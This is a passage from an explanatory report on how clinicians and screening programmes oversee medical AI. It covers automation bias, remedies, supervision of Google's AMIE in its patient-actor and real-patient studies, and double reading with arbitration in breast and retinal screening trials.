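Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They think this is too much to expect of reviewers. In their view, it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already working at the limits of their time and attention and can't see how the systems work. They conclude that nobody should rely on a clinician in the loop as a failsafe.

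A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen is more hopeful. They agree that a clinician's involvement doesn't amount to oversight by itself, and Duke Health's *Comment* lists the four conditions that they think would make it effective:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- practical ability to intervene

They want hospitals to build these into purchasing, deployment and monitoring instead of relying on individual clinicians to stay vigilant. In the thyroid example, that might mean a longer appointment, published error rates for cystic nodules, and a policy that backs a doctor who declines a biopsy for good reasons.

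The Pakistani trial came close to meeting the four conditions, yet planted errors still lowered the physicians' scores. The physicians had trained in evaluating AI output and were free to reject the AI's answer. They also had more than 12 minutes for each case, which is longer than many clinics allow. However, their training was general, and nobody told them what this particular system tended to get wrong, so the trial didn't test the knowledge of the system that Van de Sande and colleagues ask for. It does suggest that a hospital could meet most of the conditions and still have a weak check on the AI.

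Clinicians also can't detect some failures by reviewing individual cases, however much time they spend on each one. They saw the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model one patient at a time, and as Sánchez points out, no individual could have judged the model's performance across a whole population.

So Toro-Tobon and colleagues seem right that clinician review can't serve as a failsafe. No other layer is a failsafe either, and a reviewer who catches a third of the errors and rarely turns a correct decision into a wrong one is still worth having. The harm comes when a developer, purchaser or regulator accepts a riskier system because they assume a doctor will catch nearly every error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The four conditions are probably most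 useful for deciding whether a hospital may count review as a layer at all.

According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor W. Nicholson Price II wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight roles for now, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators and hospitals to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that are safe without constant clinician oversight. That would help rural clinics and poorer hospitals most, since they are the least able to spare the time for careful review.

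### Remedies and what they cost

The best-supported remedy for over-reliance on AI is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, though it doesn't eliminate it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After committing to an answer, they saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, and could change their own answer.

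The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%). The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who saw the AI's suggestion at the outset, did worse when the advice was wrong, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to when they saw it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

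A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has to do the whole task and then compare the two answers, so the AI may improve the decision but can't save time. The extra work may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis, but it would defeat the purpose of drafted messages, because a doctor who has already written a reply has no use for a draft. The clinician's answer also has to stay hidden from the AI, or the model may repeat it, as in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues.

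Showing sources takes less effort, but it can help or mislead physicians. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Still, a citation that looks relevant seems very persuasive, whether or not the answer is right.

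CORA's results also show that carefully filtering an AI's answers can reduce accuracy. Based on Chanda and colleagues' percentages, CORA alone was right on about 88% of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated. The physicians ended at 82.6% across all the questions, so they would probably have scored higher by accepting every answer. A remedy that made them more sceptical of every answer could have lowered their accuracy further.

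Explanations have a mixed record, as the X-ray experiments described earlier showed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A doctor can check a marked polyp by looking at the spot, but checking a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found fewer misplaced acceptances and rejections when physicians could read a model's reasoning trace, but it measured how they ranked outputs, not how they treated patients.

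Researchers are still testing warnings about confidence. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a registered trial of 50 physicians that began in January 2026. Physicians in the trial see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal is only as good as the confidence estimate behind it, and language models' own estimates are often poor.

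Engineers can also make the model harder to steer, which requires no extra work from the clinician. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced how often the model repeated potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it took 20 times the computing and could also discard a good idea that appears in only a few runs. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure required much less computing. In the three models they tested this way, it recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. A hospital could add that statement to every request, including those from doctors who feel certain.

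## Physician supervision of AI systems that talk to patients

A clinician who reviews an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan. When an AI interviews a patient, however, the reviewer relies on evidence the AI gathered, and a symptom it never asked about may not appear in the file. Supervising physicians already face this problem when residents, nurse practitioners and physician assistants see patients. Google has adapted that kind of supervision to AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that questions patients by text chat. In a 2025 study with actors playing patients, physicians reviewed AMIE's work after the chat. In a later study with real patients, a physician watched every chat live.

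### Taking the history first and approving the advice later

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, the version for delayed review. The system is modelled loosely on the supervision of physician assistants. It takes the history but may not give individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a test, a drug or a change of diet. A physician decides later what to tell the patient. The advice is at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale because a physician authorises each message, but the AI already conducts the interview by itself, since nobody approves its questions.

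Three agents, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, divide the work. The dialogue agent takes a general history and updates its summary as the patient answers. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help distinguish between them. It then reads the summary back, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the conversation.

The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts per turn. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

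The third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard note with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses with reasons (assessment), and the next steps (plan). The agent then drafts a message to the patient. Each part builds on the earlier ones, so an early omission can distort the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely.

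The physician's review screen, which Google calls the clinician cockpit, shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. A physician who reads the transcript can find the missing abdominal pain. The physician can edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

### The study with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians worked by text and were barred from giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians graded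 the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| "Red flag" symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (graded by an AI) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
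| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The guardrail figures depend on what the grader counts as individual advice. One person judged each interview, and when three medical students labelled earlier AMIE chats for such advice, they agreed on only 80% of turns. None of g-AMIE's interviews definitely contained advice, compared with 15% of the physicians' and 5% of the other clinicians'. In a typical borderline case, g-AMIE said that a more detailed log of the patient's blood pressure would be helpful.

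The physicians' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. They improved its diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. This fits the break-even rule, since g-AMIE's diagnoses were already fairly accurate. Vedadi and colleagues add that regression towards the mean could explain some of the pattern, since a very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to improve. The edits improved g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations but tended to weaken its choice of tests. The physicians also seemed good at correcting details that g-AMIE had made up.

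The graders considered the reviewing physician's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3%, they thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately. That is a poor result for a review layer that let 93.3% of the messages through, but the graders were not necessarily right. Nobody had told the reviewers what kind of clinic to assume, and they made some edits to help with billing or inform other clinicians. A grader with a different clinic in mind could reasonably have wanted different edits.

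The comparison with the clinicians needs even more caution. Vedadi and colleagues describe the workflow as built around the AI and unfamiliar to the people in the study. Physicians usually learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis as they go, and they are used to telling patients what they think. The clinicians got no special training in text consultations or in withholding advice. One clinician told an actor that blood work was on its way before any reviewer had approved it. The results show that g-AMIE suited this workflow better than the clinicians did. They do not show that it would take better histories than clinicians do in their own clinics.

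Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation did in an earlier Google study. But the two figures come from different experiments, and typing is slow, so the saving compared with an ordinary appointment could be much smaller. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

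### Real patients with a physician watching

The first test of AMIE in a working clinic used live supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited patients with urgent care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician. The study had no comparison group of patients who had appointments without AMIE.

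Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss at the appointment. The supervisor was therefore the only person who could step in while a patient was reading them. One of seven internal medicine physicians followed each chat over a video call with a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, with instructions to interrupt in any of four situations:

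- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the interaction
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient to address concerns and correct errors. The patient's own clinician was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

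The supervisors never stopped a chat under these rules, but they stepped in with a comment three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a higher count, with corrections or additions in as many as six chats.

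By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two people turned out to meet an exclusion only once they were chatting, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their chart. None of the patients needed to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't show how AMIE would handle someone who did. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they used the system.

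AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, with that diagnosis in the top three in 75% and ranked first in 56%. Physicians determined the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed it, and the treating clinician may have read AMIE's list before making the diagnosis, so some of the agreement could reflect AMIE's influence on the clinician.

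Graders who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. But they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many also had AMIE's transcript, whereas AMIE had only the chat. A system with less information about a patient has good reason to consider more diagnoses and propose more tests, but those tests cost money and the patient has to undergo them.

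*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Google has also developed a version of AMIE that manages a disease over several visits (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*) and one that holds video consultations, so far in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*) acknowledge that the Boston study can't show whether AMIE improves on a clinic's usual way of working. They say larger controlled studies are planned. For supervision, those studies would be a more useful next step than extending what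 AMIE can do.

### Live watching compared with later approval

A live supervisor can correct a false statement while the patient is still there, or send someone with chest pain to an emergency department at once. A review that evening would be too late for either, so systems that rely on later review need a separate route for emergencies. Physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases asked for one, along with ways to phone the patient or order tests directly, because the interface only let them send the message to the patient or request a follow-up.

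Approval after the conversation is better suited than live supervision to checking the plan. The reviewer can see the whole case and reread the transcript, and no advice should reach the patient until the review is finished. The supervisors in Boston never saw AMIE's management plans, which the researchers stored for grading, so they couldn't have caught the impractical ones while watching live. But in delayed review, a long, fluent note encourages automation bias in the reviewer.

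Live supervision also takes far more physician time than later approval. If a chat lasts 20 minutes and the conversation afterwards takes five, the supervisor has spent 25 minutes before another clinician sees the patient. If the 40% saving from later approval holds, a case that would have needed a 20-minute text consultation takes about 12 minutes to review. The video link in Boston also required a laptop or desktop computer, which ruled out people who had only a phone, and device problems kept roughly 7% of enrolled patients from completing the study. Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision resource-intensive but think it can serve as a gold standard for safety oversight. Live supervision makes sense for a first trial, but it would be hard to justify as a permanent arrangement in a clinic that is short of doctors.

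Some services combine review during the conversation with review afterward. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan Health, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and when it ends, reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. The doctor doesn't have to watch constantly but must be available throughout every conversation.

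Passing the transcript to the next clinician adds a layer of review only if that clinician reads it. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned in Boston, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. The researchers had to email transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. g-AMIE's workflow prevents this failure by holding the message until a physician approves it, although a physician could still approve it after barely reading the case.

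Both arrangements are weak against a question that the AI never asks. Suppose a patient describes breathlessness, and the AI doesn't ask about recent surgery, which raises the risk of a blood clot in the lung. The transcript reads smoothly and the note contains no false statement. A reviewer will notice the gap only by thinking of the question independently, and must then contact the patient to get the answer. Physicians declined to send g-AMIE's message in only 6.7% of cases, even though its interviews had missed more than a third of the red-flag symptoms on average. (Those lists were deliberately broad, and Vedadi and colleagues wouldn't expect even a very good clinician to cover everything on them.)

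A live supervisor has a better chance of getting the missing information, because the patient is still there to answer questions. The supervisor in Boston who asked about symptoms of a possible emergency did roughly this. But supervisors also have to think of the question, and they can't examine the patient through a text chat.

Graders who reviewed the Boston transcripts with a structured form did find gaps. They rated AMIE's questions about past illnesses as inadequate in two of the 98 chats, about family history in four and about medicines in one. A hospital could similarly give its reviewers a short list of essential questions for each complaint, with the unasked ones highlighted beside the transcript. Neither study tested such a list, and it would miss any question its writers had also forgotten.

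## A second independent reader and the settling of disagreements

In breast screening, the second reader has the same X-ray images as the first and can repeat the whole reading. A physician who reviews an AI's interview can't do the same, because the answers to any questions the AI didn't ask are missing. Many European screening programmes already used two readers before AI, and they learn within a few years which women had cancer. That is probably why the largest tests of layered review involving AI have taken place in these programmes.

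### Two readers and a panel

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe the routine at a Stockholm hospital. A radiologist examines two views of each breast and calls the examination normal or abnormal. A second radiologist does the same without seeing the first one's answer. If both call it normal, the woman receives a negative result. If either calls it abnormal, two radiologists (not necessarily the same two) discuss the images and decide whether to recall her. A recalled woman has more imaging, and a biopsy only if the suspicion remains.

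The panel discussion removes most of the false alarms that arise when either reader can flag a case. Among 55,581 women in the Stockholm study, at least one of the two radiologists flagged 4,104. The panel recalled 1,629 of them, and 250 of the women recalled had cancer.

Other programmes make the second reading less independent. In four of the five British services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Three services arbitrated only disagreements, while the other two sent every proposed recall to arbitration, including those both readers agreed on. Double reading also misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which screening found about 70% to 72% of cancers.

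### Where the AI goes

AI can take the place of one of the two readers, while people still settle disagreements. In triage, the software's risk score determines how many people read the examination. With a safety net, the radiologist reads the images first, and an alert appears only if the radiologist calls the examination normal but the software rates it highly suspicious.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations, most of them simulations on past mammograms. Replacing one reader with AI found about as many cancers as double reading (a ratio of 0.98), but its effect on recalls was uncertain (the confidence interval ran from 10% fewer to 39% more). Using AI for triage also found about as many cancers, with 11% fewer recalls and between 44% and 70% fewer initial readings. They warn that replacing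 a reader may simply move the work to arbitration.

Removing arbitration can also increase recalls. In one German simulation, either the AI or a single radiologist could recall a woman without a panel reviewing the decision. Recalls could have reached 25.5% of women, compared with 13.4% under ordinary double reading.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, tested triage at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Sossavi and colleagues set out what followed from the score:

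- From 1 to 7, one radiologist read the examination without the AI's marks on the images.
- At 8 or 9, one radiologist read it with the marks.
- At 10, two radiologists read it with the marks.
- In the top 1% of risk, the radiologists recalled the woman unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

A person read every mammogram, and the software never made the final decision. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

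| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
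| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so the number of false alarms barely changed.

A programme can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and a more sensitive search finds more of those too. A programme can't biopsy every woman with a normal result to see what it missed, so it has to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due. Some interval cancers are new and fast-growing, and no reader could have seen them. But random assignment should spread those evenly between the groups, so a real difference in the total would reflect cancers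 that one kind of reading missed.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result only just met that standard. Lund University, which ran the trial, headlined its announcement *AI support in breast cancer screening: Fewer missed cancer cases*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant.

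The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The higher sensitivity calls for the same caution, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

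MASAI is still strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most women without a large increase in missed cancers. It can't separate the effect of triage from that of the marks on the riskier images, because the AI group had both. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported in early 2026 that MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening with results. The Spanish trial described earlier, also published in 2026, put each examination through both routes instead of randomising.

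### Stockholm, Germany and elsewhere

ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study by Dembrower and colleagues, added AI as a third reader. The AI had no access to the radiologists' answers, and they had no access to its answer. A woman's images went to the panel if any of the three readers flagged them. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could calculate what different combinations of readers would have found.

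| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled by the panel | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI produced 21% more flags, but the panel recalled 4% fewer women and found 11 more cancers. On its own, the AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and missed 23 that at least one of them caught. A radiologist and the AI therefore shared fewer misses than two radiologists did, which matters because a second reader is there to catch what the first misses. For every 100,000 women, the replacement would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 panel discussions, which would take up less than half of the time saved.

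The row for AI alone shows almost as many cancers as two radiologists found and about half the recalls, but a human panel still reviewed everything that the AI flagged. The study can't compare interval cancers between the combinations, because every woman went through the same combined process.

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues described earlier, was the largest of its kind when it appeared in 2025. Adjusted detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were about the same. The AI's safety net selected 3,959 examinations for a possible alert, but radiologists had already called many of these suspicious, so the alert appeared only 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

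This order avoids part of the automation bias in ordinary review because the radiologist commits to an answer before the alert appears. But radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used its viewer for examinations tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Much of the increase in detection also came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women.

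Other programmes have also reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives Danish figures in which detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' reading workload fell by about a third. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. The review pools this study with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD but advises against using the pooled figure because the three tested different things, which seems right given how much the AI's role varies between them.

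### When the panel discards a correct flag

The panel protects women from false alarms, but it can also discard what the AI has added. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD that followed flagged cases through the panel's review.

| Who flagged the examination | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
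| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel recalled women flagged only by AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist. Yet AI-only flags led to about ten cancer diagnoses per thousand, compared with about five per thousand for flags from a single radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues think the panel was inclined to dismiss the AI's flags because it knew that two radiologists had already looked and found nothing. Those two negative readings were relevant evidence, but a flag from one radiologist also came with two negative readings, one from the other radiologist and one from the AI, and the panel gave those less weight.

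The panel presumably kept the most suspicious cases the AI flagged, so the cancer rate among those it discarded would be much lower than 22%. It therefore doesn't follow that the panel should have recalled everyone the AI flagged. The investigators planned to count the interval cancers among the discarded cases.

In a British study published in March 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, researchers replayed past screening of 50,000 women with Google's AI as the second reader and had 22 human readers arbitrate 8,732 cases. After arbitration, sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points. But the arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recommendations to recall 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, while 28 had appeared later as interval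 cancers and 52 had been found at the next screening round.

Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases, the AI hadn't marked the right place, so an arbitrator who looked at the marked spot and saw nothing had a good reason to dismiss the flag. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still dismissed the flag. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer along with other places, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms available, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated with AI. Perhaps arbitrators saw that a suspicious area had looked much the same on earlier mammograms and were reassured.

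These arbitration decisions seem to remove much of the AI's advantage. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that, in a linked study of past screening at five services, the AI would have found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. After arbitration, the study of 50,000 women showed only that the AI arrangement was no worse. Disagreements also take time. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* notes that pairs of AI and human needed arbitration more often than two humans did, and Imperial reports that reading work fell by 32.1% rather than by half.

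German radiologists likewise rejected 1,156 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know whether these rejections mostly spared women needless tests or mostly missed cancers. They plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the women had cancer.

### Readers who see the first answer

In Stockholm, the first readers worked blind. In four of the five British services, the second reader could see the first reader's answer, and so may not have been independent. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this kind of reading with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and read every case with the first reader's marks on the images. Random assignment determined whether the marks came from an AI or from one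 of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. The marks were always plain boxes, so their appearance didn't reveal their source.

The results cover 1,760 readings of single breasts. The first reader was wrong in 446 of them, and the second reader corrected 213 of those (48%). The second reader also changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones (5%). By the earlier formula, a second reader with those rates breaks even when the first reader is wrong about 10% of the time. Here the first reader was wrong in a quarter of readings, so the review was worthwhile. But most of the corrections removed false alarms. In the 52 readings where the first reader missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20.

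Some of those cancers may have been hard for anyone to see. But the absence of marks on an image may also have persuaded the second reader that there was nothing to find. The study had no group of second readers who worked blind, so it can't separate the two explanations. The English screening data discussed earlier suggest that seeing a colleague's decision has at least a modest influence.

The second readers agreed with 92.8% of their colleagues' readings and 80.3% of the AI's. Much of the gap arose because the AI marked more healthy tissue, but the readers also responded differently to its marks. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the marks came from the AI. But the final decisions were still less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI's readings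 contained more errors for the second readers to fix.

Knowing the source helped. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had made the marks, and in 13.6% when they didn't. This comparison pools human and AI marks, so the gain may not come only from knowing about the AI. However, all the second readers had studied a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and they could use it properly only when they knew the marks were the AI's. That makes the result some of the better evidence for known-limit disclosure, although the readers also knew they were in a study full of cancers. (One of the researchers works for the AI's manufacturer.)

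The same readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers and no correct human ones. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries. Readers knew the mark was the AI's in seven of the dismissals and didn't in six, so hiding the source from a panel might not prevent many such dismissals. The AI's frequent false alarms may have made all its marks less believable, or its correct marks may have been on less obvious cancers.

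A second reader who sees the first answer is therefore only partly independent, like a nurse who is told the first result before double-checking it, but correcting half of the errors is still valuable.

### The same design with photographs of the eye

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) applied the Stockholm design to photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They looked for age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy, and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) in 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had each labelled every photograph without seeing any other answer. The researchers combined the AI's answer with one specialist's and used another specialist's label to settle disagreements.

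| Disease | Sensitivity, AI alone | Sensitivity, two specialists and an arbitrator | Sensitivity, AI, one specialist and an arbitrator | AI misses that the specialists corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 92.9% | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 93.1% | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% | 17–20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.4% | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% | 0–1 of 2 |

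The AI arrangement needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, depending on the choice of specialists, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 without AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly for diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion, so the design carried over fairly well to these two conditions.

Macular degeneration was harder because the specialists disagreed about it. One of them called 17.4% of the photographs positive and another only 7.8%. When the two specialists who called fewer photographs positive worked with the AI, they outvoted many of its correct answers. Sensitivity fell from 92.9% for the AI alone to 84.2%, while specificity rose from 93.8% to 99.7%. None of the specialists knew the AI's answers, so distrust of AI can't explain the missed cases, and any majority vote will discard a correct answer that only one reader gives.

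The voting rule also explains why the specialists removed most of the AI's false alarms but corrected few of its misses. If the AI called a diseased eye healthy, both specialists had to disagree with it to correct the miss, and when the disease was hard to see, at least one of them usually agreed with the AI.

The study has weaknesses that matter for anyone planning to copy it. The arbitration was only calculated from old labels, and a real arbitrator who could see the AI's answer might behave quite differently. The specialists' own labels helped define the correct answers, which probably favoured the human pairs. On the other hand, two of the four authors work for the company that makes the AI, and the researchers left out photographs too ambiguous for a definite answer.

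### What most clinical decisions lack

In screening for eye disease, as in breast screening, readers answer one yes-or-no question, so a computer can detect a disagreement and send the case to a third person. Much of medicine doesn't work this way. For example, two doctors writing treatment plans for the same patient will differ in dozens of details, and somebody has to work out which differences matter before anyone can settle them.

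The evidence is also complete before the reading starts. Arbitration can't correct for a gap in a patient's written history, because two readers of the same history will make the same error and agree.

The delay is also acceptable in screening, because the women usually have no symptoms and a few days' wait for a panel seldom matters. A wrong recall is unpleasant, but it normally ends with more imaging. Of the 1,716 women recalled in Stockholm, 1,302 didn't need a biopsy. But a patient with suspected sepsis can't wait for a panel, and no later test can undo a wrong dose of a drug.

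Screening programmes eventually find out who was right, through biopsies, interval cancers and the next screening round. They also have many patients to learn from, although more than 100,000 women were too few for MASAI to establish whether interval cancers had fallen. A clinic that renews prescriptions may never learn that a renewal was a mistake, because a patient who feels worse can stop taking the drug or see another doctor.

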